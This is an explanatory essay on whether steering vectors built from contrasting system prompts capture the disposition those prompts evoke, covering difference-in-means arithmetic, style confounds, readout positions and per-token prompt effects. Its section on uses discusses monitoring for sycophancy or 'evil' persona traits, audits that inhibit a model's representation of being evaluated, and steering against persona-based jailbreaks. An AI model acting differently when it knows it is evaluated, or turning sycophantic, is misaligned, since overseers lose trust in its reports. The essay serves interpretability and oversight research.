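# Does a Steering Vector Derived from a Prompt Capture the Disposition the Prompt Evokes?

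## Prompts, activations and steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it writes, to change how it behaves. They often compute the vector by running the model under one instruction, running it again under a contrasting one, and subtracting the second internal state from the first. If the first instruction was to be cautious, they call the difference a caution vector. That name may be inaccurate, because the two runs probably also differ in wording, length, tone and the kind of character the model plays, and subtraction doesn't separate these differences from the difference in caution.

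Suppose a developer gives a chatbot the instruction "You are a cautious adviser", and a user asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. With the instruction, the model advises her to hold back six months of expenses and read the lease first. Without it, the model's advice is more favourable to the investment. A steering vector built from the instruction may or may not have the same effect.

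### How a prompt reaches the reply

A language model predicts the next piece of text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) splits this process into five steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an ID number. A lookup table turns each ID into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, which alter it based on the other tokens. A final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

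An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how the layers fit together. Each token has a running activation, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it, so a researcher can add a vector at a middle layer and expect it to affect the layers after it.

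Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones by a learned measure of relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies in a mixture of the tokens' information using those weights.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights. Its tokens go through the layers like any others, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that the reply's tokens can access the prompt only through attention. If the prompt contains the word "cautious", that word affects the fortieth word of the reply only to the extent that attention heads draw on the prompt or on later tokens that already carry its influence. Those later tokens include the reply's own words, so once the model has written "Before you commit any money",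 the rest of the reply is more likely to be cautious.

So a steady tendency in behaviour, such as caution, does not require a constant activation inside the model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The emotion vectors it studied represented whichever emotion was relevant at the current token, and did not by themselves track any character's state over time. The model could still keep track of such states by attending back to earlier tokens.

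### Adding a vector

The intervention itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation of a token at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly v is applied, and h' is what the next layer receives. For the adviser, v would be the average activation under the cautious prompt minus the average under a prompt such as "You are a reckless adviser". If h and v had three numbers instead of 2,304, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0.5, 0, −0.1) and α = 2, then h' would be (1.2, −1.0, 0.3).

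The researcher can also measure how far the activation points along v by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding up the products. In the example, the result is 0.05 before steering and 0.57 after. Adding v always raises this number at that layer, so the increase is not evidence that the advice has changed.

The standard explanation for why steering vectors work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in the space of activations. A famous example comes from older word-embedding models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are, and judges the strong one almost certainly false. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single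 vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. This shows that a direction need not have one fixed meaning, but because Hewitt set out to find such a vector, it doesn't show how often vectors taken from prompts behave this way.

Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by optimisation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, a method they called activation addition. In the best-known case, they subtracted "Hate" from "Love", and the steered model continued "I hate you because" by saying how beautiful "you" were. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. (The conference version gives the first author's surname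 as Rimsky, so the method is also cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) They used multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction. In the larger of their two models, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had very little effect on the same kind of test.

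By then, researchers were naming vectors after broader traits, such as corrigibility and caution. Turner and colleagues could check a "weddings" vector by counting wedding words, but no similar count exists for these traits.

### What would count as capturing a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones the prompt never mentions. A model with the cautious adviser's disposition would be careful about the restaurant, and also about mixing two medicines or deleting a database without a backup. It would still name the capital of France as readily as before. Whether a model has this disposition depends on what it recommends, though cautious advice usually comes with hedging. A blunt "No, keep the money" is cautious advice even though it contains no hedging. A reply that opens with "It depends on your circumstances" and then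 tells her to invest everything only sounds cautious.

Asking the model about its disposition is also not enough to show that a vector captures it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector in four models. They applied the same vectors at the same strength while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A vector that makes the chatbot describe itself as careful therefore might not change its advice about the restaurant.

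*AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrast pairs automatically, tests whether a vector has captured refusal or sycophancy by checking that it raises the behaviour on 120 prompts where it is relevant, leaves it low on 100 where it is not, and keeps the text fluent throughout. This seems a sensible minimum, but the relevant prompts for each behaviour are all of one kind (harmful requests for refusal, leading claims for sycophancy), and a disposition should show up across many kinds.

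### Four claims about one vector

Someone who says "this vector is caution" may mean any of four things, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported the others.

| Claim | What the researcher does | What should happen with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Measures activations along the vector | The readings separate the cautious prompt from the contrasting one |
| Sufficient | Adds the vector without the prompt | The model gives cautious advice |
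| Specific | Adds the vector and checks other behaviour | Facts, politics and arithmetic stay as they were |
| Mediating | Keeps the prompt and removes or replaces the part of the activation along the vector | The advice stops being cautious, because the prompt was acting through that part |

Directions that distinguish two conditions are easy to find. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. They built two directions by different methods, and each separated the invented from the real almost perfectly. The two were nearly at right angles to each other, so there are many ways to tell the conditions apart. When they added the difference-in-means direction, the model refused less and made up more, the opposite of what one would want from a vector that detects invented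 places. They attribute this to the vector having picked up differences in prompt structure. For output format, however, a single direction taken from the model's output weights both distinguished clean JSON from JSON inside code fences and switched the model from one to the other.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a case closer to the adviser. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have cashed in, and Walsh and Barkett asked whether a model represents this distinction and acts on it. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 756 matched prompt pairs in Gemma 3 4B. The vector separated the two kinds of prompt on held-out examples, including some that a different model had written. They then added it while the model chose wagers of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager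 rose by about 12 francs when they steered towards "paper" and by about 7 when they steered equally strongly towards "cashed in", though it should have moved in opposite directions if the vector controlled the choice. The vector could therefore distinguish the prompts but was not sufficient to control the wagers. Some other vector might well shift them, since the study steered one small model at one layer and about a quarter of the test prompts gave no usable comparison.

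A vector that is sufficient to produce one behaviour can also change others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models and found that successfully steering one behaviour often changed others significantly. For instance, steering against hallucination shifted the political leaning of the models' answers, sometimes to the right and sometimes to the left.

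Mediation is the hardest of the four to establish, and the question about prompts depends on it most. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probe, a direction that normally separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, shifted along with their answers. But most of the persona's influence in these experiments did not go through the truth directions, since removing them shrank the effect by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect.

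Successful steering also does not show that a vector captures the disposition the prompt evokes. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the model's representation of the language. The direction was one way to control something the model probably stores in several places. Similarly, a vector could make the chatbot cautious through a mechanism that the cautious prompt does not activate.

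### What people use the vectors for

The main uses today are monitoring, auditing and control of a model's character, and a wrong name does different damage in each.

For monitoring, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, with its activations when it does not. Developers can then watch for shifts along the resulting vector during a conversation or during training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with 275 roles to track how far models stray from their default helpful character. Models stayed close to it in coding conversations but drifted away in therapy-like ones. A vector used for monitoring only has to be readable, but it must measure the right thing. If the "caution" vector really measures hedging, the monitor will miss the chatbot recommending the restaurant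 in careful prose and raise a false alarm when it bluntly says "No". The truth probe has this defect as a lie detector, because under the persona it leaned towards "true" on false statements.

Auditors use vectors to investigate what causes a behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and checked whether its behaviour changed. Anthropic ran such tests again on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. (Vectors for such work need not come from prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use the outputs of single neurons.) In an audit, a mislabelled vector leads to a false explanation. If the vector for "being evaluated" also carried formality or a readiness to refuse, and the model behaved worse without it, the auditor would wrongly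 attribute the whole change to reduced awareness of being tested. If the vector missed most of what the model represents about being tested, the auditor might see no change and wrongly conclude that this awareness doesn't affect behaviour.

A misnamed vector matters less when developers use it for control, because they can measure the result directly. Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below a threshold along their axis, and cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four capability benchmarks. That result holds even if the axis is misnamed. A wrong name becomes a problem when developers rely on it in cases they have not measured. Anthropic also adds trait vectors during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait from bad data, and uses them to flag data likely to instil it. A "recklessness" vector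 that mostly captured a breezy tone would flag documents for that tone and miss soberly worded ones that recommend reckless gambles.

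## What subtracting activations keeps and what it cancels

The adviser's caution vector is a difference in means, the average activation on the cautious side minus the average on the reckless side. The researcher records the activations at one layer and one readout position, which may be a single token or several. The vector's contents depend on these choices, on the prompts, and on what the averaging and subtraction remove.

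### The persona-vector recipe

Researchers who want a vector for a character trait often follow Anthropic's persona-vector recipe, which later papers cite as Chen and colleagues (2025). It needs only the name of a trait and a short description. Kocielnik and colleagues, who adapted it for risk-taking, give the numbers. For caution it would go like this:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair asking for caution and the other for its opposite. It also writes forty questions that give caution a chance to show, and a scoring rubric.
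2. The researcher sets half the questions aside for testing. The target model answers the other twenty under every prompt, ten times each, which gives 1,000 responses per side.
3. A judge, which is another language model, scores each response for how strongly it shows the trait. The researcher throws out responses that don't match their prompt, such as a reckless answer under a cautious prompt.
4. For each remaining response, she averages the activations over all the response's tokens.
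5. She averages these over the responses on each side and subtracts. This gives one vector per layer, and she picks a layer to steer at.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) print some of the prompts from their version of the recipe. For empathy, one prompt is an instruction to respond "with deep understanding", and the other is an instruction to respond with detachment and focus only on facts. The model answers questions such as how it would support a friend who has just lost a job. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and they kept responses to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the cold prompts that scored below 50. The two instructions differ in more than empathy, since only the cold one includes a focus on facts.

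Other researchers vary the layer and how they collect activations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers at layer 20 of 28, while *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the layer about halfway through the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts without responses and takes the activation at each prompt's final token. It also notes that people use "difference of means" loosely, sometimes for a single pair with no averaging.

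The judge's filter matters because models do not always do what the prompt asks. Kocielnik and colleagues left it out, so one model's averages included replies beginning "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences" under both the bold prompt and the cautious one. Such replies make the two averages more alike. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found the filter crucial when applying the recipe to models early in training, which often fail to express the trait at all.

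But the filter checks only the trait, and it could make other mismatches worse. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 replies under the cautious prompts hedge, and the other 300 are blunt but just as cautious. If the judge rates hedged replies as more cautious, it might pass 95% of them and 60% of the blunt ones. Hedged replies would then rise from 70% to 79% of the remaining cautious replies, adding more hedging to a vector that already had too much.

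Whether the researcher filters single responses or pairs also matters. *Persona Vectors in Games* keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50, so both sides always cover the same questions. If the researcher filtered responses individually, most of the remaining answers to the restaurant question could come from the cautious side, and the vector would then contain a little information about restaurants.

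### The arithmetic of subtraction

Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts:

h = b + q + d + s + e

Here b is whatever is present in all of the model's activations, q comes from the user's question, and d is the disposition. The term s stands for incidental features such as tone, length and format, which this section calls style, and e is random variation between responses. Real activations may not be a simple sum of these terms, but the problem appears even when they are.

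If both sides use the same questions, b and q have the same average on each side and cancel. The random part averages out over many responses. What remains is

v = (d₁ − d₀) + (s₁ − s₀)

where 1 marks the average under the cautious prompts and 0 the average under the reckless ones. Subtraction treats d and s in exactly the same way. A feature cancels if it is equally present on both sides and stays if it isn't, whether or not it has anything to do with caution.

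Suppose a model's activations have only two axes, one for caution and one for style. The restaurant question and the model's usual state together contribute (6, 1) under either prompt. The cautious prompt adds (1, 0.75) and the reckless prompt subtracts the same amount, so the activations are (7, 1.75) and (5, 0.25). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared (6, 1) and leaves v = (2, 1.5), a difference of 2 along the caution axis and 1.5 along the style axis.

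The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of v is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so its cosine with the caution axis is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Even at a cosine of 0.8, v adds three units of style for every four units of caution, and increasing the steering coefficient does not change that ratio.

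The axes in this toy model are labelled, but in a real model the researcher sees a list of 2,304 numbers and can't tell which part is caution. The obvious checks don't help either. If she measures how far apart the two sets of prompts are along v, she gets 2.5, whereas they are only 2 apart along the pure caution axis. With equal noise along both directions, the contaminated vector is therefore *better* at detecting which prompt the model received.

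A successful steering test also doesn't show that the direction is clean. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many points in a model's training and compared each with the vector from the end of its main training run. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with that final vector but still steered the finished chat model, so a vector can evidently produce a trait while differing greatly from another vector for the same trait.

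Subtraction can also cancel something the researcher wanted. Both "You are a cautious adviser" and "You are a reckless adviser" probably make the model attend more to risk. Attending to risk is arguably part of being cautious, but if the two prompts increase it equally, it disappears from v. If she subtracts a neutral prompt instead, she keeps it, but she also keeps the effects of playing an adviser, which the reckless prompt would have cancelled.

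### What more pairs can fix

Averaging over many pairs does remove random variation, and with activations this long it has a lot to remove. If each entry of a pair's difference varies randomly with standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n independent pairs has a length of about

σ√(D/n)

where D is the number of entries. For Gemma 2 2B, D is 2,304 and its square root is 48. Suppose σ is 0.5. With ten pairs the error has a length of 7.6, three times as long as the whole vector (2, 1.5). With 1,000 pairs it falls to 0.76, and with 10,000 to 0.24. So a vector from a handful of pairs may be mostly noise, and collecting more is well worth it.

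The 1.5 units of style are a real difference between the two sides, so a larger sample measures them more accurately but does not shrink them.

The persona-vector recipe also has less independent data than its 1,000 responses per side suggest, because each side's responses come from only five prompts. A quirk in the wording of one prompt affects 200 responses, and only the other four prompts can dilute it. If all five cautious prompts share the quirk, perhaps because the model that wrote them tends to describe cautious people as polite, averaging doesn't reduce it.

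Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by introducing a confound. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two datasets. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single group of topics. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. On the skewed data, the vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The datasets were the same size, so the drop came from the skew. Removing the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583.

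Removing a direction like this requires knowing what it is. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only the parts of the vector that lie along directions where examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. This works for topic because topics vary within every concept. I expect it to do worse on hedging in a caution vector, at least if hedging varies mainly among the cautious examples, because the method would then keep the hedging direction.

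Confounds also occur when researchers haven't introduced them deliberately. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) contrasted medical questions and answers with general ones, then split the differences into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each input as a sum of a few directions. Steering with one of these directions added vocabulary from cell signalling, another framed every topic as a matter for research studies, and another made the model keep using the word "patients". They also steered with the whole difference in means on 128 general instructions and had a judge name the concept that each response had gained. The judge's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate directions.

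Part of that improvement came from selecting the most consistent directions. A medical dataset and a general one also differ in far more ways than two system prompts do, so a persona vector is probably less of a mixture than this vector. But most people would have labeled this vector "medical" and missed that it contained several different things.

### Matching the two sides

The natural remedy is to make the two sides differ only in the target. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and structure.

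Closely matched prompts can still produce replies that differ in many ways. "You are a cautious adviser" and "You are a reckless adviser" differ in one word, but their replies will differ in length, hedging, vocabulary and probably punctuation. The persona-vector recipe averages activations over the replies, so the vector includes all of these differences.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes a formal version of the difficulty. If a method recovers the concept directions only up to an unknown linear mixture, each learned steering vector may change every concept. To undo the mixture, a researcher needs, for each concept, pairs of examples in which only that concept varies. Such pairs seem achievable for happy and sad chefs, but for caution she would need replies that differ only in what they recommend.

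The questions can bring in confounds as well. In their version of the persona recipe, Kocielnik and colleagues used twelve fixed questions that they had written to probe the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. Several ask about deadlines, planning or keeping track of tasks. The bold persona replied with spontaneity and the cautious one with careful preparation, so the replies differed in conscientiousness as well as in risk. (The original recipe would have generated questions for the trait, which should help.)

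The resulting "risk-seeking" vector raised the models' self-reported conscientiousness, along with their scores on the other four traits, even though the text suggested that it would lower conscientiousness. Reading through the responses may therefore be an unreliable way to find the confounds.

Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how much of another vector's effect came from surface cues. They built vectors from opposing instructions for a card game in which turning over more cards is riskier. One instruction was "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", and its opposite was to flip very few. The model answers with a number, so a vector for "large numbers" could be mistaken for one for risk-taking. When they removed twelve directions for cues such as quantities, task wording and response format, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on risk-taking, and most of the loss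 came from the quantity cues. Vectors built from the model's own riskier and safer choices, with no instruction text, kept 74%.

The 32% figure may understate how much of the disposition the vector captures, because choosing a larger number in this game is taking more risk, so some of what they removed may belong to the behaviour. It may also overstate it, because they could remove only the cues they had thought of.

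Labels can also introduce a confound. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for good reasoning and subtracts the activations on a model's wrong answers from those on its right ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the wrong answers are mostly on questions whose correct label is, say, "contradiction", the difference will mainly capture the label. Steering with it then pushes the model towards one answer whether or not the reasoning supports it. Extracting the vector by principal component analysis instead had the same problem. Balancing the labels on each side should cancel this confound, and a factorial design, which varies the disposition and a suspected confound independently, extends the idea to style.

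### Which activations to read

The readout position also affects which differences get into the vector. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and the question but generated nothing. An average over the reply includes everything the model generated. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) picks, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction at the start of the prompt.

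Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough comparison in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They kept the methods for building and adding vectors fixed and varied only the activations used to build them. They tested three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on twenty targets in four families. Eleven targets were everyday things for the model to mention, such as coffee or dogs, and seven were personas or styles, such as angry or full of emoji. The other two families had one target each, refusing to answer and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source texts. The steered model then answered general questions, and a judge model counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

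The source text was either a prompt asking for the behaviour, the prompt followed by an answer showing it, or the answer alone. For each, the activation came from either the last token or the mean over all tokens. The table gives the average success rate over the three models, with the four families weighted equally.

| Source text | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
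| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Activations from the last token of the prompt worked best, and the mean over the answer alone worked worst, even though the behaviour appeared only in the answer.

Each score is the best result from a search over source layers, steering layers and strengths, so a developer who had to fix these in advance should expect less than 0.476. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparison, choosing the settings on some of the questions and testing on the others. The prompt's last token still beat the answer-only mean, by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. They also rescored the outputs with a second, more lenient judge. Averaged over the three models, the last token then scored 0.84 and the answer-only mean 0.63, a much smaller ratio than before. The ranking of these two sources therefore seems reliable,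 but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge.

The 0.198 score also doesn't show how well persona vectors work. The persona recipe averages over answers, but the system prompt is still in the model's context while it writes them, so the closest entry in the table is probably the 0.426 for the mean over prompt and answer. The table also averages over several ways of turning activations into a vector, some of which don't subtract anything. In Ye and colleagues' breakdown by method for Gemma, difference-in-means vectors for personas and styles scored 0.969 with the mean over prompt and answer, 0.934 with the prompt's last token and 0.670 with the mean over the answer alone.

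This probably explains much of an apparent disagreement in the literature. Anthropic had compared readout positions on a few persona traits and chosen response tokens, and Ye and colleagues note that they reached a different conclusion. For persona traits in Gemma, the two positions differ little.

### Before and after the behaviour

Ye and colleagues attribute their results to timing. They argue that the model's state just before a behaviour appears is the useful one for steering, because later states mostly record what the model has already written.

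To capture the state before the target more directly, they wrote prompts that break off just before it. The prompt for dogs contains an instruction to talk about dogs, three examples of doing so, and an unfinished answer: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Vectors read from the last token of such prompts scored 0.39 in Llama, 0.64 in Qwen and 0.63 in Gemma, better than any of the six sources in the table for all three models.

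When the behavior is a style, the model's states before and after it are hard to separate. Halfway through an angry answer, the model has already written angrily and is about to do so again, so a mean over the answer contains both kinds of state. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks with one short answer each, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Once the model has answered "small" to "big", the task is finished. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it, though the averaged vectors still had some effect.

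This supports the explanation, but the two sets of vectors differed in more than timing. The vectors taken before the answer came from the last token of prompts that contained an instruction, worked examples or both. The vectors taken after the answer were averaged over a question and answer with neither. Some of the gap could come from the missing instruction.

Another test went back to the answer-based vectors for the original twenty targets. For each target, Ye and colleagues took a direction u from the states just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vector v:

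v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u

Here v·u is the component of v along u, as it was for activations earlier, and v′ has no component along u. For vectors from the mean over prompt and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. These vectors therefore worked partly because they contained the direction from before the behaviour. But more than half of the success remained in every model, and its source is unclear. It could come from the answer itself, or from parts of the earlier state that a single direction u doesn't cover.

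Anthropic derives its persona vectors from responses, but reports that activations along them rise before a response begins and predict which persona the model is about to adopt. A vector averaged over responses thus seems to capture some of the state that precedes them.

Reading the activations before the behaviour still does not separate disposition from style, because a model that is about to give cautious advice is usually also about to hedge.

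### Subtracting a matched ending

The state just before the behaviour also reflects much of the immediate context. In the dog example, the model is about to name something that relieves stress, and it would be in much the same state without any instruction about dogs. Ye and colleagues checked this by running the final question and unfinished answer alone. The average cosine similarity between these activations and those from the full prompt was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen.

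Their remedy, which they call tail subtraction, is to subtract the activation for the ending alone from the activation for the full prompt:

v = average of (h_full − h_tail)

Both texts end in the same words, so what those words contribute by themselves should largely cancel. An ordinary contrasting prompt doesn't guarantee this. In these experiments, the contrasting prompts had their own unfinished answers, so the differences between the endings went into the vector.

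The table shows success rates for vectors built from averages, again with the four families weighted equally.

| Model | Target prompts only, nothing subtracted | Contrasting prompts subtracted | Matched endings subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction again came first in every model when the main direction of variation replaced the average. It scored 0.862, 0.590 and 0.770, against 0.769, 0.475 and 0.650 for contrasting prompts.

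For the adviser, the matched ending would be the restaurant question and perhaps the first words of a reply, without "You are a cautious adviser" in front. Subtracting it removes the effect of the restaurant question and keeps everything the instruction added, including the hedging and the effect of being given any instruction at all. Subtracting a prompt with "You are a reckless adviser" would have cancelled that last effect. In terms of the earlier sum, tail subtraction removes q more thoroughly than a loosely matched contrast does, but may well leave more of s. The success rates can't show whether it does, because the judge only checked whether the target behaviour appeared in readable text, so a caution vector that also doubled the length of every reply would have scored just as well.

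## How a prompt's effect differs from a constant vector

Developers usually add the same difference-in-means vector, with the same coefficient, at every token of the reply. A prompt such as "You are a cautious adviser" influences each token through attention, so it may change some activations a lot and others very little. Even a vector free of hedging and politeness could therefore have a different effect from the prompt.

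### Measuring the prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte treat the prompt itself as a steering method. They take a reply that the model wrote under the prompt and run that same text through the model twice, with the prompt in front and without it. At a given layer, the prompt's effect on token i of the reply is

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the prompt) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ to token i's activation in the run without the prompt gives its activation in the run with the prompt. So prompting amounts to steering with a separate vector for each token.

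Both runs contain the same reply, so the contribution of its words largely cancels, as the shared ending does in tail subtraction. This avoids the mismatch between replies that affects persona vectors, but Δᵢ still contains more than caution. If the prompt makes the model more likely to hedge in its next few words, Δᵢ includes that tendency too. A method that reproduced every Δᵢ perfectly would copy the prompt's incidental effects along with its effect on the advice.

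### When a constant vector would be enough

A constant vector can replace the prompt at a given layer if two assumptions hold. The first is that the prompt pushes every token along a single direction, so that

Δᵢ = αᵢv

with the same v throughout. The second is that the strength αᵢ is the same at every token. Together they turn Δᵢ into αv, which is ordinary steering. Heyman and Vandeputte consider the first assumption a reasonable approximation wherever a layer has a direction for the trait. The second, they find, is wrong.

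If either assumption fails, a constant vector can only be a compromise. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, work out the best one. They use differences in the output of the attention step, not in the whole residual stream, but the algebra is the same for any set of vectors. The task is to choose v so that the total squared error

Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ − v‖²

is as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σᵢ(Δᵢ − v) = 0, so the best v is the average of the Δᵢ. They offer this as a justification for the common practice of averaging contrasting activations. The same result shows what a constant vector leaves out, because the average contains nothing of what varies from token to token.

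Suppose the cautious prompt pushes four tokens of a reply in the same direction, with strengths 9, 1, 1 and 1. The constant vector pushes every token with the average strength, 3, which is a third of the prompt's effect on the first token and three times its effect on each of the others. Raising the coefficient until the push on the first token reaches 9 makes the push on the others nine times too strong. If a prompt pushes one token by 4 and another by −4, the average is zero, so the constant vector pushes neither.

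Mazzawi and colleagues recover some of this variation by adding a matrix as well as a vector. The matrix multiplies the activation, so the correction can differ between tokens. It is a sum of simple terms, one per token, each combining the correction for that token with the token's activation. They put these corrections into every layer of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and removed the instruction. The altered model added and multiplied numbers as accurately as the prompted one, and 6.2% of its rewrites of toxic comments were toxic, compared with 6.7% with the prompt. It correctly translated 93% of French words, compared with 97% with the prompt, but named the right capital for only 48% of countries, compared with 79% with the prompt.

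Mazzawi and colleagues also used the method to store small made-up dictionaries. The altered model recalled 91% of a 32-entry dictionary, but its accuracy fell considerably when the question used a different template from those used to derive the corrections. None of these results separates the vector's effect from the matrix's, so they don't show how well the constant vector would have worked alone.

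### Where prompts push hardest

Heyman and Vandeputte measured the length of Δᵢ in Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, across replies to a prompt asking for sycophancy. The length varied greatly between tokens and was consistently high at sentence boundaries and at what they call branching points, where the reply could turn sycophantic or not. They saw similar variation for other traits and models.

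In the adviser's reply, the prompt could affect what comes after the end of a sentence, because the next one could begin "Before you commit any money" or "What a wonderful opportunity". Once the model has written "hold back six months of", the next word will probably be "expenses" with or without the prompt. A constant vector is applied as strongly there as at the start of the sentence, which may be one reason that strong steering damages the text.

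The effect also varies by layer. In some layers the prompt contributes almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternate with layers where it contributes more widely. The accumulated effect levels off around the layer that Anthropic found best for adding persona vectors. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was the last one with a large new contribution or the one directly after it. Most of the prompt's effect has built up by then, which may explain why steering at a single well-chosen layer works.

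### Training a vector to imitate the prompt

If the trouble is that strength should vary, a steering method could learn when to push. Heyman and Vandeputte replace the fixed coefficient with one that depends on the activation:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + β)

Here w is a learned direction that picks out tokens where the prompt has a strong effect, and β sets a threshold. Below the threshold, λ is zero and the method does not steer the token. The user can still strengthen or weaken the trait with the overall coefficient α.

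They trained v, w and β on replies in which the prompt had worked, according to a judge model. One training target was to make the activations match those under the prompt, at the steered layer and all later ones. The other was just to make the prompted reply more probable. They also trained constant vectors in the same ways, with λ fixed at 1. This comparison separates the benefit of varying the strength from that of training.

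The test used Anthropic's persona data for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Judges scored the steered models' replies to the held-out questions from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Stronger steering usually raises the trait score and eventually lowers the coherence score. The comparison therefore uses each method's estimated trait score at the coefficient where its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The trained methods below were all trained to match the prompt's activations.

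| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
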